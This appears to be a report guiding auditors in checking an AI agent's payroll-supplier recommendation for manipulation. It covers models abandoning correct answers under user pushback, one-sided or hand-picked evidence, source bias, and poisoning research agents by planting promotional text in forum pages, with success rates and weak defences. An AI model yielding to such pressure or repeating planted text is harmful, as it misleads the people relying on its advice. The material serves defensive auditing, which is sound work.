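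In experiments by Yang and colleagues, emotional appeals and bad arguments added nothing to the effect of plain repetition. A plausible argument may be more effective. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* describes a test in which users suggested wrong answers to probability problems. Performance fell by 34% when the suggestion came with a mistaken solution that another model had produced, compared with 11% and 7% for the two other kinds of justification. An employee who knows payroll well could supply a convincing wrong calculation, so an auditor should check any figures that accompany an objection.

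More reasoning helps when a question has an answer that can be worked out. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle at maximum reasoning. On personal choices, Claude's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT's barely changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%. The extra reasoning takes time and money, and on 14 questions Claude reached its limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments) in some conversations before finishing a reply.

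*Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges, such as asking an agent whether it is sure, turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not fix answers that were already wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with enough space to reason before answering could use a challenge to correct themselves. An overseer who wants a second opinion on a recommendation should therefore give the agent room to work through the evidence again, rather than only asking whether it is sure.

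Making the agent stubborn would also have a drawback, because employees are sometimes right. *Room to Reconsider* discusses evidence that suppressing sycophancy inside a model also suppresses its agreement with users who are correct.

The firm can leave room for justified corrections by having the agent save its first recommendation and requiring a reason and a source for every later change. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end began right after the first push, so an auditor who is short of time can start by comparing the answers before and after the first objection. If the employee only insisted and gave no new information, the finance director should see the first answer as well. If the employee supplied a new fact, the auditor can check it, add it to the original question and ask it again in a fresh session, without mentioning which supplier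 the employee prefers.

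## Checking who chose the evidence

An agent with an empty memory and no bias from training can still recommend the wrong supplier if someone with a stake in the decision chose the documents it read. Fact-checking may not reveal the problem, because every document may be true.

Suppose ten customers have reviewed Cedar, five favourably and five unfavourably. Before reading any reviews, the agent gives even odds that Cedar is sound. Two customers in three would review a sound supplier favourably, but only one in three would do so for an unsound one. Each favourable review therefore doubles the odds that Cedar is sound and each unfavourable one halves them. After *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable reviews, the odds are

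$$2^{\,f-u} \text{ to } 1$$

Together, the ten reviews leave the odds at 1 to 1. But the employee passes on only four favourable reviews and one unfavourable one. If the agent takes these as a fair sample, it will put the odds at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Including one bad review only slightly weakens the employee's case and makes the selection look honest.

The agent's arithmetic is correct if the five reviews were picked at random. If the agent knew that the employee always shows four favourable reviews and one unfavourable one when the ten allow it, it would learn only that the ten include at least four favourable reviews and at least one unfavourable one. That is true of 96% of sound suppliers and 44% of unsound ones, so the odds should rise only to about 2.2 to 1.

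The calculation also assumes the reviews are independent. If the four favourable reviews all repeat one customer's opinion, together they should double the odds only once, and the unfavourable review would bring the odds back to even. Models often miss this kind of repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that reworded versions of one claim can sway a model if they dominate its context, and that step-by-step reasoning doesn't correct the error.

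### How far true but one-sided documents move a model

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models arguments about 107 contested issues, such as school uniforms and drone warfare. People had written the arguments for other people, and the questions were neutral. All nine models changed their position on many issues when the arguments favoured one side. But one-sided arguments had no effect on some issues, and in 39% of model-issue combinations, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments.

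*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 210 contested questions. The researchers added 588 one-sided documents to a collection that the model searched. Two people checked 252 of these documents and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. The researchers scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and averaged the scores.

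When the added documents made up 6% of the debate documents on a topic, the average was already +0.12 or −0.13, depending on which side they supported. The table shows the results when they made up 19%, with and without two remedies. The first was to warn the model that its documents might be unbalanced and tell it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. The second was a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral.

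| Remedy | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Instruction only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Quota only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Both | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The instruction alone did little because it couldn't supply the missing documents. The quota worked much better, but Yang and colleagues designed it for questions with no accepted answer. If nine out of ten reports on Birch describe a serious security breach, a quota of two for and two against would make Birch look much safer than it is. An auditor can use a quota to make sure the agent has read the opposing case, but shouldn't assume the two sides deserve equal weight.

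Usman likewise found that changing which ordinary evidence an agent read could steer it when changing the order alone did not.

### Steering an agent that reasons perfectly

Telling the agent who supplied the evidence and why helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an interested party can steer even a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly what that party is doing. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply to a supplier.

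Suppose 30% of payroll suppliers are sound, and the agent recommends a supplier if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no further information, the agent would recommend none of them, and with a perfect test it would recommend the sound 30%. The seller instead proposes a test that every sound supplier and three in seven unsound ones would pass. For 100 suppliers, the results would be as follows.

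| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsound | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the suppliers that pass are sound, so a pass raises the probability that a supplier is sound from 30% to exactly 50%, which is just enough for the agent to recommend it. The agent therefore makes a recommendation 60% of the time, even though it starts from the correct base rate of 30%. If the test passed any more unsound suppliers, the probability would fall below 50% and the agent would stop recommending anyone.

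The test is also useless to the buyer. The agent is right about 70 of the 100 suppliers, recommending 30 sound ones and rejecting 40 unsound ones. It would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected all 100 without a test.

The seller can't do better than 60% because a rational agent's beliefs must average out to its starting belief. Let *p* be the starting probability, *t* the agent's threshold and *q* the share of suppliers it recommends. The seller does best when a pass brings the probability exactly to *t* and a fail brings it to zero, so

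$$qt + (1-q)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{p}{t}$$

when *p* is below *t*. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% would cut the seller's best result from 60% to 40%. However, if the evidence is honest but imprecise, a higher threshold also makes the agent reject more sound suppliers.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The seller and the agent both start from the 30% figure.
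- The agent knows the test's design, including the share of unsound suppliers that pass.
- The seller chooses the test before knowing the result and must report the result truthfully.
- The seller wants a recommendation whether or not the supplier is sound, and the agent has no other source of information.
- The agent recommends the supplier when the probability is exactly 50%. Otherwise, the seller would have to pass slightly fewer unsound suppliers.

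Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker truthfulness condition is enough. The seller may withhold some or all of the result, as long as the agent knows which test the seller ran and can verify whatever the seller reports. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a seller who can't make a binding promise can still do as well as one who can, provided that the seller can always run at least one test and the agent has a response that the seller never prefers to the original outcome. In the supplier example, that response would be rejection.

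The assumption that the agent knows the test's design favours the agent. If the agent wrongly believed that only sound suppliers could pass, the seller could pass every supplier and get a recommendation every time.

In the payroll case, Cedar might offer a trial using only employees on fixed monthly salaries. Every sound payroll system would pass, but so would many that mishandle overtime or employees who join mid-month. The results would be genuine, and Cedar might describe the trial openly, so the finance director should ask how often an unsound system would pass and have someone other than the seller choose the test cases.

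### When scepticism forces disclosure

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the seller decides what information will exist. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who already has the information and only decides how much to reveal. He may withhold facts but can't lie, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom proved that the salesman then discloses everything relevant, because a sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld.

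The same reasoning applies to Cedar's reviews. If the agent knows there are ten reviews but receives only four favourable and one unfavourable, it can assume that the other five are unfavourable. That makes four favourable and six unfavourable, so the odds fall to 1 to 4. The employee does better by handing over all ten, which gives even odds.

The argument fails if the agent doesn't know how many reviews there are. Milgrom acknowledges that the proof only works if the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in later research is that full disclosure breaks down when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the seller can't prove there is no more.

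Sometimes the seller may have nothing to report. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor stays silent, and the buyer can't tell whether the silence means a poor product or an inconclusive test. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers sellers with private costs of disclosure. For example, Birch might withhold an excellent security audit because publishing it would help attackers. An agent that assumed the worst would then treat Birch unfairly.

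Milgrom also shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may present the most favourable ones. A rational buyer allows for this by assuming that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one presented. An agent that reads five documents out of hundreds faces the same limit, but the experiments with one-sided documents suggest that models don't adjust enough for it. In the payroll case, the agent may not even know that an employee with a stake in the decision picked the files.

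Scepticism therefore works only if the overseer knows what is missing, so a list of the available documents is useful even before anyone reads them. But the list won't show what a badly designed trial failed to collect, such as the information about overtime.

### Which sources models trust

An agent that isn't given documents selects its own, and models prefer some sources to others. Khan, Amani and colleagues tested 12 mostly small, older models on news outlets, academic publications and online shops (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They attached different source names to content with the same meaning and asked each model to choose. The larger models had strong preferences, which were largely the same across those models.

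The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 news events. For each event, the models chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them or swapped them between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even when those outlets' names appeared on right-leaning articles. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

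*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran their own web searches. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, showing each one in every position on the list.

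Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three areas. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
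| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Some of this gap could reflect real differences that the requirements didn't cover, such as a hotel site's cancellation policy. So Song and colleagues also swapped the source labels on pairs of equally suitable items, leaving their titles and descriptions unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often with the preferred label. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for papers. Across all the models, it ranged from 2.5 to 65 points. These figures come from consumer and academic searches, so they don't measure how strongly an agent would favour a particular publisher of software reviews.

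One cause seems to be that models use the source to fill in missing facts. If a product's description leaves out the price, an agent may assume its preferred retailer is cheap. The researchers tested three remedies on five models, which had chosen the preferred retailer's product 69 to 96% of the time.

| Remedy | Change in choices of the preferred retailer |
|---|---|
| Add the same suitable price to both products | Down 3 to 28 points |
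| Tell the agent that the source has no relation to the price | Between down 1 point and up 1 point |
| Tell the agent that the less favoured retailer is usually cheap | Down 7 to 23 points |

Adding the missing price is the best of these for a real purchase because it gives the agent better information. Telling the agent that the other retailer is cheap replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and an employee could use the same kind of instruction to help Cedar.

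Training can also create or weaken a preference. In experiments with three small models, Song and colleagues invented retailers and attached one retailer's name to the better product in 80% of the training examples. When products were equally suitable, the models then chose that retailer 70 to 75% of the time. Before training, the models chose Amazon over three real competitors 54 to 63% of the time, and this fell to 50 to 52% after training in which Amazon had the better product in exactly half of the examples.

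Telling an agent what to look for worked better than telling it to ignore the source, which did little. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. The finance director should specify the facts that matter, such as the five-year cost and the error rate, and have the agent find them for every supplier.

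### Useful trust and how someone could exploit it

An agent should trust some sources more than others. A medical journal deserves more weight on a drug than on a computer program, and models' choices partly reflect this. In a test by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. Song and colleagues also found that sources whose items met users' requirements well tended to receive higher preference scores.

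Hiding every source name would therefore remove useful information along with the bias, because the agent could no longer tell an independent audit from a post on Cedar's blog. In the review example, the agent might be right to multiply the odds by more than two for an audit but leave them unchanged for the blog post.

But a manipulator who knows which sources a model prefers can exploit that preference. The employee could supply praise for Cedar from a publication the model trusts and equally good reports on Birch from an obscure one. A seller could offer its product through a favoured retailer. Models largely agree about sources, so the manipulator may not need to know which model the firm uses.

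Khan and colleagues warn that a manipulator could also impersonate a trusted source, because models rely partly on how a name looks. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. The model evidently didn't always recognise the two as the same organisation, so it may also fail to notice when a similar name belongs to someone else. An auditor should confirm on the publisher's own site who published each important document, though outsiders can add false text even to a genuine site.

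### Three records to ask for

The auditor should start with a full list of what the agent retrieved, including the search terms, every result, the pages the agent opened, the pages it cited and the reason for leaving out the rest. The search terms matter because "Cedar payroll awards" and "Cedar payroll errors" will return different documents. For files the employee attached, the list should also name the folder or collection they came from.

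This list is needed even when the citations are accurate. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that a report can cite every source correctly and still rest on a one-sided sample. An agent that finds a supporting document early may search for similar ones and stop before it finds any opposing evidence.

They tested this on 36 questions, using a publicly available research agent and a fixed collection of documents for each question. One version of the search results listed supporting documents first, and the other listed opposing documents first. The agent started with the same search in both versions, but by the fourth search its search terms differed in 64% of the paired runs. After the agent had chosen two documents, their average position (for, against or neutral) differed from that of the whole collection in 49% of runs.

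Xiao and colleagues also developed a statistical correction, which reduced that figure to 31%. It uses the recorded probability that the agent would choose each document, which a firm may be unable to get from its supplier. If the collection is small, the auditor can read all of it and compare it with what the agent read. For Cedar, the whole collection is split five to five, while the agent's sample is split four to one.

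A difference like this doesn't prove that anyone interfered. Five reviews picked at random from the ten would include at least four favourable ones about 10% of the time. Twenty picked at random from 40 evenly divided reviews would include at least 16 favourable ones only about once in 5,600 draws. Even then, the cause could be the search engine's ranking or the agent's own preferences, so the auditor should find out who or what made the selection before blaming the employee.

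The list also can't include documents that the search never found. A second search by someone independent helps if that person doesn't know which supplier the employee prefers and chooses their own search terms. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* recommends deliberately retrieving dissenting views, so the second searcher should look for the best case against the recommendation. Running the same search with another company's model is a weaker check. Song and colleagues compared models on 12 common sources and found only two that some models preferred and others avoided.

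The overlap between the two searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 relevant documents and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second search found a third of the first search's documents. If it also found a third of all the relevant documents, there are about 30, and the two searches together found 18 of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will usually be too low if both people use the same search engine, because they will tend to find the same popular pages.

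The remaining record is a rule for choosing sources, which the firm writes before anyone sees the results. For the payroll decision, the rule could require the same items for every supplier: a recent independent security audit, a price based on the firm's number of employees, and interviews with three customers whom the supplier didn't choose. It could allow suppliers' own material only if the write-up labels it as such. If the agent can't find an item, it should report the gap instead of guessing from the supplier's reputation.

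Medical research has a similar safeguard. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. This prevents researchers from quietly changing the design once they see the results. But registration doesn't make a design fair. In the supplier example, the seller also fixes the test in advance and tells the agent exactly how it works. The rule therefore needs the same independent review as the sub-questions.

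A fixed rule can exclude something important that nobody expected, such as a news report that Cedar is about to close its support centre. The firm can allow people to add such documents if it records each addition, as it would a change to the aggregation rule. Whoever adds a document about one supplier should run the same search for the others, because there may be similar news about Alder or Birch that nobody has looked for.

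## Checking for text planted in sources the agent already uses

Even if a firm stops its employees from hand-picking the evidence, an agent that searches the web still reads pages that strangers can edit. Someone who wants to promote Cedar may only need to comment in a forum thread the agent already reads, rather than publish a new page and hope the agent finds it.

### Why dozens of searches can lead to the same page

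A deep-research agent turns one question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. For the payroll decision, it might search for reviews, prices, complaints and comparisons. Because these searches all concern the same subject, a popular forum thread can rank highly in all of them, so running many searches doesn't guarantee a broad survey.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how often this happens by putting 176 questions to three openly available research systems. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, local restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. All three systems used Google's search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. The researchers counted pages from eight platforms, such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-written.

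| System | Different pages retrieved per question | Share of pages that were user-written | User-written pages retrieved for two or more questions in a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 54 |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 163 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 40 |

Reddit supplied 54 to 71% of the user-written pages, depending on the system. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one product comparison. STORM retrieved the most pages per question and also had the most repeats, so searching more widely didn't remove the dependence on repeated pages. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, so an edit to one of them could reach users of both systems.

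The researchers chose subjects on which people value advice from strangers, so the figures don't describe web searches in general. On weight-loss supplements, no system had more than one repeated user-written page, perhaps because health authorities' sites dominate the results. An auditor can measure how much a particular decision depends on such pages by asking the agent the same question in ten wordings. If one forum thread turns up for eight of them, it is worth examining closely.

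Commercial products differ widely in how often they cite user-written pages. These pages made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). Zhang and colleagues could see only which pages the two products cited, and the products may also have read pages they didn't cite.

### From a planted sentence to a recommendation

The researchers simulated planted text without changing the live web. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and, when a chosen page appeared, added a short passage to it promoting an invented product or business. Otherwise, the software left the results unchanged.

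They recorded three events for each run. Exposure (*E*) means that the search returned the altered page to the agent. Citation means that the report cited that page, and mention (*M*) means that the report named the invented product. A report can cite the page without naming the product. No report named the product without exposure, so the overall chance of a mention is

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

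where the last term is the chance of a mention once the search has returned the page. The table gives the results when the researchers added about 13 words to the search result for a single page.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, all runs | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Citation, only runs with exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
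| Mention, only runs with exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

For Co-STORM, the overall chance of a mention is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%. The study's best-known figure, 38 to 51%, is the mention rate in runs with exposure. The abstract overstates the attack's success by describing this figure as the share of generated reports that cite the planted text. Across all runs, 22 to 37% of reports named the product. When the researchers altered three pages per topic, the rates were 42 to 62% with exposure and 33 to 46% overall.

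In these runs the agents read only the search engine's extract from each page, typically about 25 words. Adding the planted words to the extract assumes that the search engine would choose them from the page, which it might not. A second experiment avoided this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved. The invented product appeared in 30 to 53% of reports with exposure and 18 to 31% of all reports.

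How often an agent retrieves planted text can matter more than how readily it repeats that text. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM 460 varied questions about medical supplements and planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist. When the search returned the altered text, Co-STORM mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. But the search returned that text for only 21.5% of the questions, so the overall mention rate was 10%.

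The effect of planted text also depends on its subject. When systems were exposed to the text, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies.

The experiment made the attack easier in some ways. The researchers chose each page by looking at the same system's earlier searches, which a stranger might not be able to see, and they didn't test how long planted text would survive on a moderated forum. Newer models might also be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini. But the planted text came last and promoted things that don't exist, which made the attack harder. A real seller could promote a real product, with a website and customers to back up the claim.

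### What the defences caught

Blocking user-written pages stops this attack because the planted text never reaches the agent. It also removes real customers' experiences, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse. The loss they measured was small, though. When they blocked the eight platforms, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and a grading model's average score for its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and wouldn't show the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, but it leaves unknown how much blocking harms the reports. For payroll, a forum may be the only place where customers complain about Cedar's overtime calculations.

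Blocking also fails if someone plants text on a hacked site or an editable page outside the eight platforms.

Three lightweight statistical tests for unnatural wording did poorly at telling 300 planted passages from 300 genuine ones. They scored 0.62 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model had written the planted passages, and they were more fluent than people's own posts. A filter that removes odd wording would therefore discard genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

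A language model could instead read each passage and judge whether it is promotional. Checking only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33 to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't measure how many planted passages such a check would find. It would also flag some honest customers' comments, because customers often recommend products by name.

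Comparing whole reports didn't expose the planted text either. An altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the same topic were to each other. This is a weak test, because adding one name hardly changes the rest of the text. An auditor who reruns a question should compare the recommended suppliers and the reasons given for each.

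The planted wording may disappear as the agent works, so an auditor should open the original page instead of relying on the agent's notes. In *FORGE*, Pan (2026) tested attacks on research agents and found that repeated summarising turned an obvious slant in the planted content into a factual premise. On ten questions, a defence called root query anchoring cut the attack's score from 38.5% to 18.3%.

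### What companies and forums report

Outside the laboratory, it is much easier to find evidence that someone planted content than evidence that the content changed an answer. Companies now pay for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or summarise it. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that offer this service. Some of this work is useful because it makes suppliers' prices and security arrangements easier to find, which helps an agent compare them. Unlike a preference planted in an agent's memory, a page written for this purpose can affect people who have never clicked on anything.

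Some marketers have tested the effect. According to Search Engine Journal, the agency Nectiv published a page of information for AI systems that included the minimum size of the brands it works with, a detail found nowhere else on its site. Within 48 hours, ChatGPT was citing the page and repeating the detail. This is good evidence that the page changed how ChatGPT described the agency, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would recommend Nectiv over a competitor. Another agency, Seer Interactive, saw a sharp rise in citations of a similar page but only a modest effect on its business.

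Shopify is a weaker case. It reportedly publishes dozens of lists of the best online shop platforms and puts itself first in all of them. ChatGPT recommended Shopify and cited those lists, but it might have recommended such a well-known company anyway. Removing the lists from the search results and asking again would show whether the recommendation depended on them.

The clearest example of a changed answer involved a trivial subject. The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy* describes a BBC journalist who used similar tricks to make Google's AI results rank him as the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist. Presumably nobody else had written about the subject, so no other source competed with the planted claim. A claim planted about a well-reviewed payroll supplier would have to compete with the existing reviews.

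In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They blamed companies that were posting there to influence AI answers, as well as surges in AI-written posts and in interest in peptides.

One of the moderators described an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone posted screenshots from an app while asking for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies and then edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderators deleted the thread because they believed the app's creators were behind it. This is reasonable evidence of disguised promotion, but no one showed that a chatbot had repeated it. The ban also stops honest users from starting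 discussions about the same treatments.

Reddit says its automated systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. It attributes the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, according to The Star, or than in the previous three months, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Neither comparison measures how much of the spam was meant for AI systems or how much Reddit missed.

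### Propaganda sites and the dispute over their effect

Governments have a motive to plant content too. The Cipher Brief describes leaked documents that set out a Russian plan to shape the information AI systems will later have about the war in Ukraine. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers.

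Researchers disagree about how much such sites affect answers, partly because they counted different things. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network in March 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots a month later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under US and EU sanctions. According to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, looked at which sources AI platforms cited on global conflicts.

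| Study | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Demos | Endorsed the organisation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Demos | Discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
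| Demos | Rejected or debunked the claim | 52% |
| FDD | Contained state-aligned sources | 57% |

The FDD figure is the highest because it counts any appearance of a state-aligned source, including when an answer cites Russian state media to report or contradict the Russian government's claims.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as false. They collected 416 answers to 13 questions. Of these, 34 cited a Pravda site, and only four used it to support the false claim. Nearly all 34 came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers found little evidence of successful manipulation and attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects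 on which a search finds few good sources.

Riddle argues that this doesn't contradict NewsGuard, because propaganda works best where there is little else to read. Both explanations can be true, since a data void explains why a chatbot cited a page and a propaganda campaign may explain why the page existed. Lawfare also distinguishes between chatbots picking up widely repeated falsehoods by accident and deliberate attempts to corrupt them. FDD says its event *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* opened with the claim that authoritarian governments are filling a gap left by established news media. Alyukov's study, which asked 13 questions on a single day, is too small to settle how common the problem is, but it suggests that obscure subjects carry the most risk.

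Intent is similarly disputed in the Demos study. Miller, who led it, reports that 98% of the organisation's audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. A critic at flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* points out that a common website plugin applies this setting by default and that Demos's own page has it too, so the setting is weak evidence of targeting. The critic adds that Demos didn't check whether the models had retrieved the claims from the web or learned them in training.

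AI companies also objected to Demos's choice of models, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. OpenAI said that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral said that the study had used its raw model rather than its ready-made agent, which has extra checks.

Propaganda can also enter a model through its training data, with an even longer delay between planting and effect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for such material in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had absorbed them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, predates most of the articles.

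It could test older material. The archive had stored one article by the Russian state outlet RT at least 17 times, and when given its opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers filter their data before training, so a page's presence in the archive doesn't prove that a model learned it.

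### What search companies' rules cover

Google counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and may lower a site's ranking or remove it from results. The rules cover hidden text, mass-produced pages that add nothing for readers, and links bought to improve a ranking. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam rules apply to AI answers, and that it added no new ones.

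These rules leave a lot of room for slanted content. They allow sites to run forums and to publish advertorials for their own readers. A short comment praising Cedar may look the same whether a customer or Cedar's marketing department wrote it. The policy also covers only Google Search, so it doesn't directly protect an agent that uses another search engine. Google's policy page gives no figures on how many manipulated AI answers the rules have prevented, and an auditor shouldn't treat a page as reliable just because Google returned it.

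### Tracing each claim to its source

The auditor should first find at least two independent sources for each name in the recommendation. Two pages are independent if neither copied the other and no single person or company is behind both. Counting links isn't enough. In the Demos study, models cited the Russian organisation's material through 437 different links, many of them on sites that repeated one another.

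Suppose the payroll agent adds a fourth supplier, Dogwood, which nobody at the firm has heard of. The auditor traces three claims from the report.

| Claim | Where it appears | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood is a leading payroll supplier | A forum comment and two blogs that quote it | Unverified |
| Cedar answers support calls within an hour | A forum thread and Cedar's own site | Unverified; ask customers |
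| Birch had a security breach in May | A forum thread and a regulator's notice | Confirmed by the notice |

A name or claim that appears only on editable pages should count as unverified. It may still be true, and Dogwood might be a good new company that only a few customers have written about. The agent can keep Dogwood on a list of suppliers to investigate, but the finance director shouldn't sign a contract with it on this evidence. The Birch example is a reason not to ignore forums, since customers may report a problem there before anyone else does.

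Checking names alone would have caught the products that Zhang and colleagues invented, but not planted praise for Cedar, which exists and has plenty of independent coverage. So the auditor also has to trace the claims that made the agent choose Cedar over the others.

If an important claim rests on an editable page, the auditor should check when the claim was added and what else that account has written. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit. On a forum, warning signs include a new account, praise for one supplier repeated across several threads, and a link added after the discussion started. Honest customers also open new accounts and edit their posts, so these signs don't prove manipulation, but they justify looking for another source.

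Edit histories have gaps. Reddit lets users hide their posting history, and PPC Land reports that moderators have seen networks of fake accounts do this to avoid detection. An old edit isn't necessarily reliable either. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of made-up articles about Russian history went undetected for over a decade.

The page may also have changed since the agent read it, or a moderator may have deleted it, so the list of what the agent retrieved should include a dated copy of each page's text. For a small contract, the auditor can trace only the two or three claims that decided the recommendation.

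## Checking how the facts were worded and laid out

A supplier can influence an agent with claims that are true and independently confirmed, because wording and position also affect a model's output. If Alder reports that it runs 98% of payrolls on time and Cedar reports that it runs 2% late, the two are equally punctual. A presentation effect occurs when a difference in wording like this one, which adds no information, changes the recommendation.

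In the classic example, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In a second version, 400 people will die for certain under the first programme, and the other offers a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but people tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

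### How often wording changes the advice

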